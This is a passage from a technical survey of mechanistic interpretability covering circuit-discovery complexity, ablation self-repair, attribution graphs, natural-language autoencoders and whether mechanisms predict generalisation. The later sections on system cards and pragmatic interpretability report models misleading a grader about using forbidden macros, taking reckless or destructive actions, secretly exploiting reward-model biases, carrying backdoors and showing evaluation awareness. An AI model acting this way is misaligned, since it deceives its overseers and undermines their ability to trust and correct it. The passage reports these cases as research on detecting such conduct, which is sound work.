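Even a short explanation is of no use if nobody can find it. This leads to a mathematical argument:

1. To explain a behaviour, researchers must find the small set of neurons responsible for it.
2. No fast method can guarantee to find that set in every network, even approximately.
3. Slow methods would never finish on a large model.
4. So researchers cannot rely on finding the circuits of large models.

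Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved results of this kind for MLPs, which are a component of transformers. Their basic problem is to find, for a given network and input, a set of neurons within a given size limit that produces the network's answer without the others. The obvious method is to try every set, but a single MLP layer in the small GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, so the number of possible sets has 925 digits.

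Cleverer methods exist, but the problem is NP-complete. This puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Adolfi and colleagues worked through many variants:

| What the researcher wants | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that gives the right answer on one input | Intractable |
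| A small set that does so on every possible input | Intractable, and probably harder still |
| A small set whose removal changes the answer | Intractable |
| A small set that carries over another input's answer when patched | Intractable |
| Neurons that respond to one list of inputs but not to another | Fast |
| A set of any size that gives the right answer on one input, with one neuron it cannot do without | Fast |

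The difficulty remains even in a network with few layers. Also, no fast method is guaranteed to find a set that exceeds the smallest possible one by at most a fixed number of neurons.

The problem in the last row of the table is much easier. One can solve it by starting with the whole network, removing neurons one at a time until the answer changes, and then putting the last one back. If removing every neuron changes the answer, this takes at most 3,072 runs for a layer of 3,072 neurons. The remaining set gives the original answer, and removing the neuron just put back would change it, but many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method works in much the same way. They think this explains why it finds interesting circuits that often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

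These worst-case results mean that any fast method would fail on some networks, but those networks may look nothing like the ones training produces. Finding the best possible weights is also intractable in the worst case, even for some very small networks, yet developers train enormous ones successfully because they don't need the best weights. Researchers don't usually need the smallest possible circuit either. The one-input problems in the table can also be translated quickly into a standard logic problem, for which existing solvers often work well in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

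Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree. They take their results as a reason to ask easier questions rather than give up. The proofs rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network, but leave open whether any particular language model can be explained. For the study of generalisation, the most worrying result is how much harder it is to explain a network's behaviour on all inputs than on one.

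### When the rest of the model compensates

Researchers often judge what a component does by removing it. The argument from redundancy is that this can mislead them:

1. When researchers remove a component, other components change what they do.
2. The experiment therefore measures a component's importance together with the rest of the model's response.
3. So a component that matters a great deal can look unimportant.

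McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and found that a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Late MLPs that normally lowered the answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. They named this effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, could not be the cause, because the model was trained without it.

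Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in several model families, on ordinary text and with single attention heads. They defined

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Researchers found self-repair in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better after losing a head that had been helping. They concluded that the effect was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

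Part of the apparent self-repair comes from normalisation, the step that divides the residual vector by its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. By a rough measure, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Another cause is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The score then falls by only 0.3, as if the model had repaired 0.7 of the damage.

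Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition accounts for much more of the effect. They asked four open models whether statements were true, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried over half of the signal for the answer. They then varied that signal, with λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. A later neuron's contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

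contribution = own + γλ

For example, if own is 1 and γ is −3, the neuron contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed. The neuron responds to the signal in the same way in all three cases, but someone who compared only the intact model with the damaged one would think that it had changed its response to compensate for the damage.

Of the 81 directions Ahmad and colleagues examined, mostly the outputs of single neurons, 68 reliably depended on the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. The weights alone also partly predicted how strongly a direction responded. This is encouraging because researchers could anticipate some of the compensation before removing anything. But the team chose directions that promote or suppress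 words for truth and falsehood, and the linear fit held only within the signal's normal range.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the circuit GPT-2 uses to choose between "Mary" and "John", in which eight backup heads make up for the loss of the three main name movers. They prove that measuring components one at a time in an intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method therefore measures each head's importance with and without the name movers, and ranks heads by how much their importance grows when the name movers are removed.

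The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, so the method was not simply detecting that the model was impaired. Adding the heads it found to the circuit reduced a measure of how incomplete the circuit was from 0.47 to 0.24.

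The two 2026 studies describe compensation differently, one as backups that become active after an ablation and the other as opposition already present in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name circuit. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, and all seven opposed the signal in the intact model. Both kinds of compensation may exist, and an ordinary ablation cannot distinguish them.

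Layers also counteract one another in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the average cosine between the two additions was about −0.2, which means the second cancels a fifth of the first if both have the same length. The pattern appeared during training. It was absent from GPT-2, on which researchers have done much of their circuit work, so treating each layer's output as a lasting contribution could fail on newer models.

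Researchers can reduce these problems. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting components to zero, which disturbs normalisation most, and recommend holding the normalisation fixed during an ablation. They also point out that finding a circuit only requires knowing whether a component matters, and partial compensation will seldom make a very important component look irrelevant. Removing components in combination and varying a signal by degrees help with the remaining cases. Redundancy is a strong reason to distrust simple ablations, and it makes reverse-engineering slower. But the regularities that Ahmad and colleagues found suggest that compensation is a mechanism that researchers can study too.

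### Labour and interactions

Suppose researchers could correctly label every neuron. A critic could still argue:

1. A model's behaviour depends on how its parts act together, often over thousands of tokens.
2. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts.
3. Working out even one mechanism takes skilled people a long time.
4. So people will not work out enough of them to explain the model.

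The 36,864 neurons of the small GPT-2 form about 679 million pairs and 8 trillion groups of three. The labour is also an obstacle. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, in which researchers needed months of intensive work to identify a group of components involved in one task. These components explained the model's performance less well when the task's format changed slightly. Longer texts probably add to the difficulty. Patrawala and colleagues found that with each additional 1,000 tokens of context, layers partly reversed the layer before them about one more time per token.

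Counting combinations exaggerates the problem, because most of them presumably have little effect. It is also possible to measure many interactions at once. For two components u and s, the interaction is

effect of removing both − effect of removing u − effect of removing s

Another head could have seven such interactions with the three name movers: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect when the name movers are removed equals the sum of all seven. This measurement helps researchers choose which heads to examine, though it does not identify which interaction matters. The number of measurements grows only in proportion to the number of candidate heads.

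The main answer to the labour problem is that AI agents can now run the experiments. Goodfire's agents have described individual neurons, but explaining how several components work together is harder. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents on circuits that researchers had already located. One came from a paper published after the commercial models' reported training cutoffs, so the answer was less likely to be in their training data. The stronger models usually proposed explanations with some basis in the evidence. They failed more often at testing these explanations, because their plans left out necessary experiments or their code did not run properly.

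Better models will probably make fewer coding errors, but people may still not notice when an agent has tested too little, because a wrong explanation can sound right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns against judging agents mainly by whether they agree with explanations written by human experts, since those may be incomplete, as the first account of the name circuit was. The paper proposes a check based on whether components can stand in for one another in the model. This check needs no expert explanation, though the paper acknowledges that it does not solve every problem with evaluation.

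The argument from labour supports the claim that full reverse-engineering is infeasible now, but agents could quickly make that claim out of date. They cannot remove the problem of length in the same way. A million correct statements about a model's parts would still have to be organised so that a person could find and understand the ones that mattered.

### Whether a full account is needed

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a full account is unnecessary, at least for safety. Meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule, and psychologists explain behaviour without following every neuron. For AI, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. They think more detailed methods have a poor record. In March 2025, for instance,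 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful requests.

If a developer can make a model more honest by strengthening one pattern, a complete circuit diagram may well not be worth the effort. But the objection about special cases applies here too. A pattern that represents honesty on ordinary prompts may not do so on unusual ones, and someone who does not know how the model uses the pattern can find out only by testing it. Interventions can also backfire, as when Li and colleagues removed a direction for misalignment and the model became more misaligned.

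Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of sparse models, defended the goal of full understanding in a December 2025 essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared it to using a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program instead of guessing from what it prints. Looking inside matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it only appears to be. He also thinks researchers can track their progress by checking whether circuits become simpler while still matching what the model does.

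Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has defended a similar goal for longer. According to Barez and colleagues, Olah and others set out the "Circuits" research programme in 2020. It treats a network as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Olah has compared this to early work with the microscope, when biologists began studying living things through their cells. He and his co-authors also conjectured that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If so, explaining one model would save much of the work of explaining the next, which is the most direct answer to the worry about labour.

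Neither defence shows that full reverse-engineering will succeed. Gao's clearest circuits come from small models trained to be simple, and the evidence on whether different networks learn the same algorithm is mixed, even for modular addition. The defenders argue that the goal is valuable enough to pursue and that nobody has shown it to be impossible. Hendrycks and Hiscott would not end the work, but they would give it fewer resources and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

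## How much of today's large models has been explained

By December 2026, nobody had fully reverse-engineered a large language model, so critics and defenders of that goal had no example that could settle their dispute. Researchers had explained parts of what large models do on particular prompts, and Anthropic was using interpretability to check its models before release.

### Tracing a single prompt

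The most detailed explanations of a commercial model come from attribution graphs, which researchers used to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and how it gets from Dallas to Austin. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's MLPs. Theirs are cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
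2. Run the model on one prompt. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head copies from each position, and the normalisation at the values they took on that run.
3. Wherever the transcoders' copy of an MLP output differs from the real output, add the difference back as an error term. The simplified model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it directly affects. The arrow's strength is a × w, where a is the first feature's activation and w is the strength of the connection.
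5. Prune the graph, keeping the features and arrows that contribute most to the output.
6. Strengthen or suppress some of the features in the original model, and check whether the others change as the graph predicts.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the arrows easy to interpret, because the input to a feature is then just the sum of its incoming arrows. For example, if an earlier feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to it, that feature contributes exactly 2.

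Pruning is necessary because about a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so the researchers group similar features to make a diagram that people can follow.

In one example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each led to features that promote the first letter of that word in the right position, and these features made "DAG" more likely. "National" had almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method doesn't explain.

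### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it. For some behaviours, the missing explanation is the most important part. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A graph would include the copied token but not how the head found it.

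The error terms leave another gap, because they have no incoming arrows and any path that leads back to one stops there. They also guarantee that the simplified model matches the original on the chosen prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Without the error terms, and with attention running normally, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model led to the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding those in which the original was more than 80% confident. The interventions in step 6 are therefore needed to test whether the graphs describe the original model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results of these interventions generally agreed with the graphs in direction and kind, with some deviations.

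Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, so they show the method at its best. Even a useful graph can leave much of the model's computation on its prompt unexplained, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the model's computation has been explained.

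A mechanism should cover many prompts, but each graph describes only one. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the transcoders' connections directly, without choosing a prompt. Accidental connections between unrelated features often made the results harder to interpret, though the approach did work for the addition of small numbers.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe in a joint review. The amount of computation required is still an obstacle. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and Kimi K3 is about 300 times larger. In mixture-of-experts models, changing an activation in one layer can also change which experts later layers use, which makes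 it hard to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of switching experts.

### Putting activations into words

Readers of an attribution graph have to rely on the labels of its features. An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation as input and, without needing labels, describes it in ordinary sentences, whereas the Jacobian lens gives only a list of single words.

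Barez and colleagues describe two early methods for using a language model to put activations into words. In Patchscopes, researchers give an unmodified model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replace the question mark with the activation they want to interpret. The model should then continue by naming what the activation represents, but it can distort or lose some of the information because it wasn't trained to read activations in this position. LatentQA trains a model, called a verbaliser, to interpret activations. For example, researchers tell a model to write its next reply with a sense of triumphant hubris and record an activation from the end of that instruction. They then train the verbaliser to use that activation to answer questions about how the model will reply.

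This kind of training works only where researchers already know the answer. The verbaliser may also learn to infer the original prompt and predict the answer from that, without detecting how the model represents it. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found these failures severe and common.

A natural language autoencoder does not need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. The second, the reconstructor R, has to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

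loss = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

If a description leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstructor should have trouble restoring it. Training has two stages:

1. Another Claude model reads passages of text and writes summaries of what a language model might be processing at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Without this stage, the verbaliser wrote nonsense.
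2. The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor gets close to the original. The reconstructor trains at the same time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation exactly. The first stage usually reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

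### Testing the descriptions

The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next, the descriptions already mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd.

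In a second, more indirect test, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not include the answer it produced. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

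The descriptions also helped the researchers find a flaw in the training data, which they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Its descriptions referred to that language long before the model wrote any of it, as though the user's first language were Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

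However, many individual statements in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the autoencoder's description included a specific source that the text didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about a person or thing in the text and 24% of its claims about a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and they recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

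*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests whether accurate reconstruction makes true descriptions more likely. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One began with Claude's usual summaries, and the other began with summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false.

| Initial summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
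|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although nearly everything it wrote was wrong. This may be partly because the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained another autoencoder only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, its reconstruction score still reached 0.67. False statements could also carry information if they vary systematically with the text, just as lists of numbers can transmit a model's preference for owls.

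The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's tests on Qwen, and its ordinary autoencoder produced far less accurate descriptions than the one for Opus 4.6. Training removed material that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within the first eighth of reinforcement learning. Still, the table shows that good reconstruction can't establish that a description is true. Each important claim needs a separate test, such as an intervention.

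### A description is not an algorithm

Even a true description covers only what an activation represents at one point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method cannot show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model uses. In one test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Together, the two methods explain why the model reported 491 rather than 492, but not how it calculated 491.

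The verbaliser is itself a large language model that nobody has reverse-engineered, so researchers cannot trace a phrase in its description back to a particular part of the activation. It could also draw conclusions that the original model never drew. Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

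Compute limits coverage here too. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to do this for every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Interpretability in system cards

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Barez and colleagues cite the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model. Anthropic reported finding a direction in the model's activations for this awareness and suppressing it to see how the model's behaviour changed.

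Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6, using 16 sets of tests. They described 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any description said that the model was being tested. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of the 16 sets, including seven on which the model never mentioned the possibility in its own words. By comparison, the method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing tests. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets they tried.

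These comparisons are fairly good evidence that the method detects something related to evaluation awareness. The percentages are less informative because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the method detected awareness less often than it appeared explicitly in the model's output.

Anthropic monitored the internal activations of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, across a large number of reinforcement learning transcripts, and analysed cases in which the model had acted too aggressively. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retell one case from the model's system card. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that no macro had been used. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, but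 its written output did not.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card, says that Anthropic's monitoring flagged transcripts with unusually high feature activations. In one transcript, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" responded to words such as "dishonest". *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were also active during some of the model's transgressions. It adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

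In the card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. An active feature alone doesn't justify the word "aware", since the feature might not influence what the model does next.

Interventions can test for such an influence. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, directions for positive emotions such as peacefulness made the model deliberate less and act more destructively, while directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Someone who knew only what each direction represented would probably have predicted the reverse. The effects of features for transgressive actions, to which Anthropic attributes a "dual role", are also hard to predict from what they represent. A feature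 that represents an action as forbidden might be active when the model takes the action, but it might also help to hold the model back. If so, suppressing the feature to make the model safer could make it more aggressive.

### The division over aims

Researchers disagree about how useful these partial explanations are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority in March 2025 after testing classifiers that detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request not in its training data. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, a classifier did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

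In December 2025, the team set aside full reverse-engineering as its main goal and turned to specific safety problems. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability. Its supporters choose tasks that they can study on current models and that resemble problems they expect with more powerful ones. They then use whatever methods work, including those that don't involve examining the model's internals. In one such task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it.

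Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of this task to compare tools. Other researchers had trained a model on an invented academic paper about 52 biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. They had also taught the model to exploit most of these biases secretly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved strangely. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done. SAEs did not reliably help. When agents could search only the pre-training data, however, they found the invented paper almost at once, and the autoencoder gave no added advantage.

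Simple methods often do well in such comparisons. Barez and colleagues cite a study of models with a backdoor that ordinary safety training had failed to remove. A linear probe detected whether the backdoor was active, ranking an active case above an inactive one more than 99% of the time. They also note that written instructions often control a model's behaviour better than changes to its activations do.

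Such results support the pragmatic approach for known problems. A researcher needs examples of harmful requests to train a probe for them, but cannot collect examples of a failure that nobody has thought of. This is why supporters of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability want a complete account. Leo Gao, one of these supporters, accepts that current methods fail strict tests of whether an explanation is faithful, and proposes starting with looser tests and tightening them as the methods improve.

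### The state of the field in late 2026

Barez and colleagues identify four further orientations in their November 2026 survey. They also judge how well each one can scale to large models and how well it would hold up if a model were deceptive:

| Orientation | Aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve particular safety problems without a full explanation | High | Medium |
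| Ambitious | Explain the model's computation completely | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form during training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and change what a model will learn | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Have AI systems carry out the analysis | Medium | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and a project can belong to more than one row. They still show a real conflict, since the only orientation rated high for robustness to deception is rated low for scalability. The survey notes that that orientation's results come mainly from small, controlled cases.

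In their survey, Barez and colleagues credit the field with extracting interpretable features, finding circuits for particular tasks and making targeted changes to behaviour. But they conclude that current methods do not fully explain many behaviours, often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models. Many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but according to the survey, researchers have hardly tested this. Different methods also use incompatible measures of success, so researchers often cannot say which one explains more.

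For the same reason, nobody can reliably say what share of a large model people understand. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined. For example, researchers would report finding no circuit for deception among the 10% of components and connections with the highest scores, rather than claim that no such circuit exists.

Even a thorough explanation of a small network may need revision. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical problems that includes modular addition. A year later, a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one covering both.

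## Whether knowing a mechanism predicts behaviour on new inputs

If a mechanism explains how a model generalises, someone who knows the mechanism should be able to forecast what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried. A fair test of this has three steps:

1. Choose an explanation using one set of inputs.
2. Use it to forecast the model's behaviour on inputs of a different kind.
3. Compare the result with a forecast that uses only the model's outputs, such as how confident it is in its answers.

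Testing an explanation on a different kind of input helps guard against its fitting only the cases it came from. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives two possible explanations for how a translation model handles gender. The model might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it might represent gender directly. Both explanations can be reproducible, so researchers can choose between them only by testing inputs for which they predict different translations, which might include a sentence about a male nurse.

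The comparison with outputs matters because people can often predict what a model will do without looking inside it. testingthewaters suggests an even simpler test, which is whether the explanation is more informative than just reading the prompt. The explanation of GPT-2's name circuit might fail this test, since someone could have thought of the confusing prompts based on it without knowing the circuit.

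### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would answer correctly. They chose five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly worked out. They changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos, and kept the changes that made the model less accurate.

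Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the key variable in the algorithm. When the task is to pick out the name that occurs only once, this variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method works as follows:

1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, use interchange interventions to find the directions that represent the variable.
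2. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activation, h_new.
3. Run it on a familiar prompt with activation h_old, but replace the part along those directions with the part from the new prompt. If the rows of a matrix Q are the directions, the result is
   h′ = h_old − QᵀQh_old + QᵀQh_new
4. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, and repeat with other familiar prompts. The more often it does, the more likely its answer to the new prompt is to be right.

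Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the same directions. If the classifier has low confidence on a new prompt, the model has probably made a mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own answer, and with probes trained to recognise wrong answers from activations chosen without regard to the mechanism. Each score in the table below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Where they tried several versions of a method, the table gives the best score.

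| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Other probes | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that occurs once | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Judge whether a price is within a range | Different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name a city's country | Example cities all in Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
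| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten prompt changes tested, and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods. On familiar prompts, other methods often did about as well. Many features predicted correctness on those prompts, but after the prompts changed, only the few that affected the model's answers still did.

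Confidence became a worse predictor as the task got harder for the model. When the example cities were in Vietnam, the model named 89% of countries correctly, and the best confidence-based method scored 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence-based score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

These results pass the test, but only for a limited kind of prediction. The method requires running the model on the new prompt and then several more times, so developers can use it to flag a doubtful answer but not to find out in advance which prompts will cause trouble. It also requires someone to propose the algorithm. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers knew roughly how the model picks an option but not how it works out the underlying law or algebra, and the method predicted only slightly better than the model's confidence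 did.

A variable that controls a model's answer doesn't always help predict when that answer will be wrong. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it makes an error later.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

A more ambitious forecast would predict a model's behaviour on a whole class of inputs before anyone runs the model on them. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues attempted this with 270 transformers of one to three layers. They trained each one to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. The valid training strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested. The invalid ones had neither property, so a model could succeed either by counting brackets or by checking the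 nesting.

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these kinds. They gave different answers on strings like `)(`, which has as many opening as closing brackets but closes one before opening it. Accuracy on the familiar kinds of string therefore could not show which rule a model had learned, just as the loss could not show which small transformers would keep the counting rule for a's and b's.

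Li and colleagues looked at which brackets each attention head attended to at the end of a familiar string. In the string `()))`, for example, more brackets have closed than opened by the third position, so the third and fourth brackets violate the nesting rule. The researchers called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other brackets in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. They expected models with such a head to use the nesting rule.

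Predicting that a model with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule was usually right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the rule requires. Checking for the head missed about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings, since some used the rule without a detectable one.

The researchers also tested a forecast that used only the models' depth, width and weight decay, and was trained on how other models had behaved. For models with familiar settings, it scored 0.95 on the same scale as before, compared with 0.85 for the forecast based on hierarchical heads. But when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the settings-based forecast fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the one based on heads scored 0.73. Looking inside the models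 was therefore more useful than knowing their settings when the models were unlike those already tested.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that uses the sentence's structure moves "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb begins with "Doesn't". Of the models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, 76% favoured the structural rule. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so having such a head was only weak evidence of which rule a model would favour.

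### A sign that is not a cause

Li and colleagues then made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that had consistently attended to violations in the unfamiliar strings followed the nesting rule less after the change. Other models had heads that attended to violations only when the last bracket was itself a violation. These models followed the rule more after the change, so the heads had been reducing the behaviour they predicted. In the models that form questions, ablating the relevant heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

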